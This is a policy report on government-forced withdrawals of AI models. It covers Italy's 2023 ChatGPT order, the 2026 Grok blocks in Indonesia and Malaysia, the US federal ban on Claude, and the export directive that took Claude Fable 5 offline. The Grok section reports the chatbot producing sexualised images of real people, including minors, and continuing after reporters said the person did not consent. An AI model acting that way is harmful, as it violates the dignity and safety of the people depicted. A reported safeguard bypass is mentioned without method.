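On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, a fault exposed some users' chats and personal information to other users. Ten days later, the president of the Garante, the Italian authority, issued an emergency order under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the order's grounds: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for collecting data to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

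The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, effective on receipt. It did not explicitly require a shutdown, but a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so OpenAI could comply only by refusing users in Italy, which it did on 31 March. According to The Decoder (2023), Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, although he thought OpenAI was following privacy law.

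OpenAI was based in the United States and had set up its first EU subsidiary, in Ireland, only a week earlier, so Italy had little to seize if the company refused to comply. Italy could threaten a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and other European authorities might have followed. France, Spain and Germany all announced inquiries into ChatGPT in April, but none blocked it.

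OpenAI blocked connections from Italian internet addresses and kept serving everyone else. Other products running on its models, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, kept working in Italy. Matteo Salvini, the Italian deputy prime minister, objected even to this limited withdrawal, complaining that young people, companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind its neighbours.

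### The conditions for return

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, held a video call with the authority on 5 April, and then asked it in writing to lift the order. The authority set its terms on 11 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April.

Two of the seven measures required OpenAI to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and to show Italian users a privacy notice before they continued. Three gave people ways to object to the use of their data, or to have false statements about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. The sixth required OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and to rely instead on their consent or its own "legitimate interest". The seventh required an age gate.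 Two further measures, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

ChatGPT came back on 28 April, two days early. The order had also changed the service in other countries. In a statement reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the authority said that OpenAI had made additional information available to users across Europe and in some cases beyond it.

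The seven measures did not require OpenAI to alter the model, so it kept the weights it had trained on the disputed data. The age gate relied on whatever age a user typed in. The authority allowed ChatGPT to return while it was still investigating whether the training had been lawful. It had used the withdrawal to obtain changes that a company could make in under three weeks. A government that objected to the model itself would need more than this, because a privacy notice would not remove a dangerous ability.

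### The fine that a court annulled

The investigation ended on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included training without an established legal basis, failing to report the March 2023 data leak and failing to run the publicity campaign as ordered. It also ordered the company to run a new six-month campaign.

OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision. The judgment was based on which country's authority was entitled to act (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company deals with the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. Ireland's authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, and the judge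 held that the Italian case should then have moved to Ireland, even though Italy had lawfully opened it a few weeks earlier.

The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm calls the result a procedural defeat for the authority that in practice amounts to a defeat on the merits (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026).

Italy could still order a sudden withdrawal after the annulment. As the judge noted, the GDPR lets any national authority concerned adopt provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Italy lost the power to impose the final penalty. OpenAI had complied with the emergency order within about a day, while the fine took a year and a half to impose and failed in court. A state may find it easier to take a service offline for a few weeks than to impose a penalty that survives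 in court, at least when the company would rather negotiate the service's return than litigate the order.

### The effect on programmers

Because the block came without warning and applied only in Italy, economists could use it as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italy with the change over the same days in countries that kept ChatGPT. If Italy and the other countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the two changes is the effect of losing access. Economists used this method in three papers on programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and reached different conclusions.

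Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the usual rate of 2.4%, in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. The effect had disappeared by the next working days. The 50% figure refers to releases, not to all programming work, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. Users without an affiliation showed no significant change on any measure.

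Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the block. Google searches for one common type of tool for avoiding blocks jumped by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day, then returned to normal over the next three. Use of a second type rose by about 9% on average that week. They suggested that output fell because people spent time restoring their access. Their data are consistent with this but cannot show that the people searching were the programmers who published less.

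They later replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain across four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, except that the share of users who closed an "issue" (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) fell from a base of 1.4% a day.

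Less experienced users, defined as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, after which the effect shrank, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to beginners losing time on errors they couldn't recognise, because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions in 2023. They could not rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

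A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite for beginners. It tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all four weeks of the block. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured as the total number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes. The loss was greatest among less experienced users. Users also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages.

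Italian users in the sample averaged 5.9 of these actions a week, so a 6.4% drop is about 0.4 actions a week, or 1.5 over the whole block. The average includes people who had never used ChatGPT and people who bypassed the block, so those who relied on it and lost access were probably affected more.

The two later papers may both be right. Beginners could have worked better for a couple of days and worse over a month, as they ran into problems they would have asked ChatGPT about. But one of Bonabi and colleagues' results suggests that something besides access was changing in Italy. They report that code reviews, discussions and similar exchanges increased by 9.6% when ChatGPT came back. They measured this against the weeks before the block, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so regaining it should have returned activity to its old level. Growing use of ChatGPT in Italy could explain the increase,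 but so could an unrelated Italian trend, which would also cast some doubt on the 6.4%.

### The effect on share prices

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, examined what investors thought the block would cost. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 EU and UK companies of similar industry, size and profitability. They treated firms in the information and professional services sectors as highly exposed because ChatGPT could do or help with many of the tasks there.

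Between 31 March and 28 April, exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. Under other definitions of exposure, the gap was between 7% and 9%. Small and young firms also did worse than large and old ones. To test whether exposed firms simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy, Bertomeu and colleagues looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt, and found no similar gap.

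The 9% is the difference between two gaps. Exposed firms elsewhere in Europe beat other firms by 4.7% that month, so the estimates imply that exposed Italian firms trailed other Italian firms by about 4%. More than half of the 9% therefore comes from a rise among exposed firms elsewhere in Europe that exposed Italian firms did not share. The block had no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole.

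Exposed firms' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. If investors had been pricing in only four weeks of lost work, the shares should have regained most of their lost value once the block ended. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block damaged confidence in these firms' long-term prospects, perhaps because investors feared more regulation. On that reading, the fall reflects what investors expected Italian regulators to do more than how much anyone depended on ChatGPT.

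The abstract of the version published in the Journal of Accounting and Economics, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts and does not mention the share prices of exposed firms. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing because both groups followed the same firms and only one had lost ChatGPT.

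All of these studies measure dependence in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT was a new website that people consulted alongside their work, and few companies had built it into their software. An insurer whose claims system now calls a hosted model thousands of times a day would lose far more than a programmer who had to look up an answer elsewhere. On the other hand, there were fewer substitutes then. Kreitmeir and Raschky name Google's Bard as an alternative that Italians could still use, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google did not launch it in the EU until July. The Italian figures can't be scaled up to predict the effect of a similar order today.

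### Grok's image editing

Grok is available in its own app and on the social network X, where anyone can address its public account. From late December 2025, many users asked it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often did so and posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed minors.

X and xAI responded by removing parts of the function in stages. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, but people could still use the separate Grok app for free. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people in countries where they were illegal.

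In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, X restricted users and then capabilities, and left the rest of Grok available. The user restriction was a poor answer to the complaint because anyone willing to pay could still use the function, and it did not prevent the blocks that followed.

Indonesia restricted access to Grok the next day, 10 January. Its government described the images as a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia's communications regulator followed on 11 January and, according to *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (The Sun Malaysia, 2026), appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings. Both countries cut off access themselves, whereas Italy had waited for the company to withdraw the service.

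Other regulators opened investigations but left Grok running. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. California's attorney general opened an inquiry on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Because so many authorities acted in the same fortnight, it is impossible to say whether the two blocks caused the broader restriction of 14 January or X would have imposed it anyway.

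The restrictions only partly worked. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in the second half of January with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. Grok's public account was posting fewer sexualised images than before. But when the reporters asked the chatbot directly, it still produced them for most requests, even after the reporters said the person did not consent.

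### How the two blocks ended

Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days. Officials had met representatives of X two days earlier, and the regulator then announced that the company "has confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator did not specify the measures, as Daily Tribune (2026) pointed out, and nothing in the announcement indicates that it had tested them itself.

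Indonesia announced on 1 February, about three weeks after its block began, that it was restoring access to Grok under supervision. X had given the government a written commitment. It covered stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, said in remarks published by MARKETECH APAC (2026) that the commitment was "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process".

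| | ChatGPT in Italy | Grok in Malaysia | Grok in Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cut off access | OpenAI, after an order about data | The regulator | The government |
| Began | 31 March 2023 | 11 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| Ended | 28 April 2023 | 23 January 2026 | Return announced 1 February 2026 |
| Length | 4 weeks | 12 days | About 3 weeks |
| Terms of return | Seven published measures, two more to follow | Safeguards that the regulator did not describe | Written commitment and continued supervision |

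In all three countries the service came back after the company agreed to change it, and the authorities kept the option of acting again. The Italian terms were the easiest for outsiders to check, because most concerned notices, forms and an age gate visible on OpenAI's website. The Malaysian and Indonesian governments wanted Grok to refuse to produce certain images, which can't be confirmed by looking at a web page.

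### Removing a service and removing a function

An inspector can easily verify a country-wide withdrawal by trying to connect from inside the country. To check whether a single function has been removed, the inspector has to make many differently worded requests on every app that offers the model, and can usually report only how often the restriction fails. The Reuters test shows that this failure rate can still be far from zero two weeks after a company says it has fixed the problem.

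The company removes a function by training the model to refuse or by adding filters that have to recognise each forbidden request. A request for a swimwear advertisement and a request to undress a classmate may both involve a person in a bikini. A filter strict enough to block the second also blocks the first, so the developer has to choose between annoying customers and missing abuse. Turning off image editing altogether would have avoided this choice but also blocked every harmless edit. X chose the narrower restriction, which gave up less but was harder to enforce.

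A weakness of withdrawing a model from a whole country is that it also blocks uses that drew no objection. Italians lost ChatGPT for translation, coding help and everything else because of objections that mostly concerned privacy notices and children. In Malaysia and Indonesia, people who had only asked Grok questions lost access along with those who were making the images that prompted the orders.

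A national withdrawal also protects people less when the harm comes from abroad. Withdrawing ChatGPT in Italy can stop a child in Rome from reading an unsuitable answer, but withdrawing Grok in Indonesia does much less for a woman in Jakarta, because someone in another country can still use it to alter her photograph and post the result on X, where her friends and colleagues will see it. A worldwide restriction on image editing would help her more, provided it worked.

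The same is true of a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. An attacker does not need to be in the same country as the victim, so a state that blocked such a model only at home would cut off its own security staff and leave foreign attackers with full access. To protect itself, it would need the developer to remove the ability, or the model, for users abroad as well. Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia did not try to order this.

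## The order to US federal agencies to stop using Claude

In February 2026 the US government told its own agencies to stop using Claude, but Anthropic kept the model online for everyone else. In Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, people lost a chatbot because the service was cut off. The US case is therefore weak evidence about whether a state can make a developer withdraw a model. However, the lawsuits that followed put many internal documents on the public record, and these show how long a very large customer took to give up a model it relied on.

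### The dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

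Anthropic refused. At 3:47 pm on 27 February, President Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, which treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with it. But he said Anthropic would continue to serve his own department for up to six months.

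### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage them. 41 U.S.C. § 4713 comes from a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law in a California district court and under the second in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). The dates below come mainly from Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

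| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the ban and the first designation |
| 2 April | The Pentagon reissues its removal order, with a new deadline of 29 September |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the second designation |
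| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority viewed the risk differently. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

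The rulings had limited bearing on the removal. In her March injunction, Lin (2026) expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other providers by lawful means, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have obliged the Pentagon to keep the model. The second designation also stayed in force throughout.

The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear it. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

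### Uses that stopped within days

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude that Friday evening or soon afterwards. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a platform for agencies to access AI. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately". The Treasury announced a ban on Monday 2 March and had removed the models from its systems by the end of the week. Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks on Claude. The California court found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders to stop using Claude, most of them within hours of Trump's post.

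The agencies took mostly the same simple steps a provider takes to remove a model, but on their own systems. An agency can take a chatbot off a menu or block a web address without changing any other software.

Some agencies cut off access to Claude before they knew what depended on it. The Department of Health and Human Services announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's models. A company that used Claude to serve the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model.

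The speed is therefore stronger evidence that agencies could obey than that they didn't need Claude. Agencies can pause a project quickly, but the disruption grows the longer the pause lasts. The injunction took effect on 2 April, less than five weeks after the ban, so these early reactions don't show how the civilian agencies would have managed over six months.

### Uses that continued for months

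The Pentagon had less choice at first. Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems when Trump gave his order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic*. Its uses included helping to sort and analyse intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a data platform operated by the software company Palantir.

Under the 6 March removal order, some uses could continue past the deadline. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) says exemptions were available "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" for critical national security work that had no viable alternative.

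On 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* (2026). In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October and were starting to deploy versions of leading models tuned for military use.

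In August, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that over 90% of Anthropic's software was gone and that the rest would follow by the end of September. Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September* reports that he told Breitbart the removal took time because the technology was part of complex systems. Michael did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. If he was counting user accounts, the rest could have included most of the difficult work.

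The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The report came 220 days after the ban and just under six weeks after Hegseth's original deadline. 정's article attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were moving towards Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The California court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned".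 A department can remove one of a supplier's products while an agency inside it adopts another, so the October report does not show that the whole federal government had given up Anthropic's models.

### What contractors had to do

A defence contractor might use Claude to write code, buy a program that calls it, or employ a subcontractor that does either. Breaking Defense points out that the company at the end of this chain may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. A mistake could put a government contract at risk.

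The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, asking them to find and report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. The laboratory set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

Trade associations whose members sell to the government told the California court, in support of Anthropic, that the ban had left "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Part of the disruption came from Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic, which went far beyond replacing a model in military software. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

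None of the officials quoted above estimated the cost of the removal. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but that figure covers the supplier's losses, including from customers who might leave out of fear of the government. It doesn't measure what agencies and contractors spent on switching.

### A model its developer could not switch off

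As part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, Michael warned in the memorandum justifying the designation that the company might "disable its technology" in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines.

Remote shutdown would be a realistic worry for an ordinary API customer, because Anthropic can cancel the customer's key. But the department or its main contractor ran the military's version, Claude Gov, on systems that Anthropic could not reach. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, alter a model after deployment or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers had to test and approve each new version before it replaced the old one. The government's lawyers later dropped the claim about remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future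 version.

This arrangement limits what a government could achieve by ordering a developer to withdraw a model. Anthropic could stop serving Claude to every commercial customer in an afternoon, but the Pentagon's copies would keep running until whoever operated the systems hosting them removed them.

Waiting for Anthropic to disconnect anything does not explain the Pentagon's slow removal of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

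### Deep dependence or slow procedure

The seven months can be read as a measure of how much the military depended on Claude. The president wanted Claude gone immediately and Hegseth had called the company's conduct a betrayal, but the military still needed until autumn. It had no other AI model on its classified networks when the phase-out began, and it allowed exemptions for work that nothing else could do. On this reading, even a government that wanted to move fast could not quickly replace a model it had built into its systems.

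The other reading is that most of the time went to procurement, paperwork and litigation. Trump and Hegseth announced the six-month period on the day of the ban, before the department had ordered its contractors to list where they used Claude, so the figure cannot have come from a full survey of the work. The deadline then moved twice without any public finding that engineers needed longer. It moved first from 27 August to 2 September, because the first removal order counted 180 days from its own date, and then to 29 September, because a second order restarted the count.

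The lawsuit probably caused that restart. Lin had delayed her injunction for seven days, so it took effect on 2 April, the date stamped on the second order. Breaking Defense found the two orders almost identical, except that the new one left out the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon seems to have reissued its order in a form it hoped would survive the injunction, and gained 27 days by doing so.

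Much of the 180 days then went to administration. The Air Force took until 21 May, 49 days after the Pentagon's order, to issue its own, which was less than a page long. The research laboratory's July letter came 98 days into the period and left 54 days for removal, although some contractors had heard earlier. Contractors who first learned of the deadline in July had less than the 60 days' notice Anthropic gives commercial customers before retiring a model.

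The need for security approval fits both readings. Anthropic was cleared to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and a rival model could be technically ready long before anyone was allowed to use it on a secret network. A department in that position depends on its current supplier, whatever the reason. But it could reduce this kind of dependence in advance by approving a second supplier, whereas software built closely around one model would still need rewriting.

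The records settle part of the disagreement by showing that nobody chose six months by measuring how much the military needed Claude, and that much of that time passed before some contractors had begun. If the October report is right and few exemptions remain, about seven months was enough to remove even the most deeply embedded uses when several rival suppliers were available. Removal could have been possible in far less time, but the published dates are not enough to determine the minimum.

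Estimating that minimum would require knowing when work on each system began and ended, and whether the replacement worked as well. The exemptions would be the most direct evidence of dependence, because the Pentagon meant to grant them only where it had no viable alternative to Claude.

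## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Unlike the February ban, which had stopped only the government and its contractors from using Claude, this order took a model away from the public against the wishes of its developer, which considered it safe to sell. This is the closest case so far to a government forcing a leading developer to withdraw a model everywhere.

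### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

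Some officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls at that point but decided against them when Anthropic cut off the company's access after an informal request.

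Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. On Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

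The two sides describe that Friday differently. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security concern. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts could be true if the ultimatum came partway through a day of calls. Either way, persuasion had failed, since Fable 5 was still online when the letter arrived.

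### From the letter to the removal

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its status page recorded the suspension 3 hours and 29 minutes later, at 8:50 pm Eastern (00:50 UTC on 13 June), a time preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

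At least one customer still had access to Fable 5 after the status entry appeared. Willison could still use the model in Anthropic's apps at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that greeted it through the API about once a minute, and it answered until 9:57 pm. Just over a minute later, he got the 404 error that customers also see when Anthropic retires a model.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the directive |
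|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page records the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon Web Services (AWS) posts a notice of removal | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 pm | The API answers Willison for the last time | 4 h 36 min |
| 9:59 pm | The API returns an error | 4 h 38 min |

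Willison's log covers one account, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. But it fits Herrera and Nolan's report that both models were offline by 10 pm. The order, which took effect "immediately", therefore took more than four and a half hours to carry out in full. Anthropic may have started preparing before 5:21 pm, since officials had already demanded a withdrawal that day.

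OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025, but Anthropic did not have to put another version in place. It used the error message to direct customers to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that was already running. Fable 5's removal is good evidence that a developer can take a leading model offline worldwide in an evening. It is weaker evidence that a developer could do the same with a model that customers had built into their work over a year, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available.

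### Why every customer lost access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes, quotes this wording. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

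Anthropic could have cut off foreigners outside the United States by blocking foreign internet addresses, much as OpenAI had blocked Italian ones in 2023. But the order also covered foreigners inside the country, and an internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

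The rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so checking passports would not have settled every case. A German engineer in Texas could legally have kept using Fable 5 with a green card, but not on a work visa. The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

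Business customers made it even harder to sort users by immigration status. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a deemed export could occur when a foreign employee used the model indirectly, through an internal tool or automated workflow. An insurer whose claims software called Fable 5 would have had to check the immigration status of every employee who used that software, and Anthropic would have had to trust the insurer to do it.

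Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for suspending everyone: the order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Lutnick had also threatened criminal and civil penalties, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to remove too much access rather than too little. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept serving Americans by asking for identity documents or making business customers certify their users. It did not bring Fable 5 back on those terms during the suspension, which lasted until 1 July, perhaps because it expected its talks with the government to succeed before it could build such a system.

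### How the removal passed through resellers

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic alone, but customers could also buy Fable 5 from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon runs its Bedrock service itself, so Anthropic had to ask for Amazon's help. AWS announced at 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Bedrock customers may have lost the model slightly before or after the announcement.

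The timing of the withdrawal is less clear for Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Google began selling Fable 5 on launch day, as Gerstenhaber (2026) announced in *Claude Fable 5*. On 30 June Anthropic promised to "re-enable access" on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that the model had been unavailable on all three. Microsoft kept offering other Claude models on Foundry in the meantime, according to Virtualization Review (2026).

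GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had been adding Fable 5 to its coding assistant Copilot in ten places, including several code editors and a phone app. On 12 June, GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement saying it had suspended the model in all ten and that older Claude models still worked.

Smaller intermediaries learned of the removal in different ways. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that the company did not know "if or when" the model would return. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records that Netlify, which hosts websites, posted a notice that requests for Fable 5 were failing at 4:25 am Eastern time, 11 hours after the directive. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident report from a company that makes software for programmers, describes users getting errors when they picked Fable 5 from a menu. Error rates in GitLab's chat service stayed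 high until its engineers removed the model.

The withdrawal did not depend on these smaller companies, because every request they passed on went to a server that Anthropic or a large cloud company controlled. Once those servers rejected the requests, neither Netlify nor GitLab could restore access to the model. Their delay affected only how soon their customers learned why the software had stopped working. By contrast, the Pentagon's copies of Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach.

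### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

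*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

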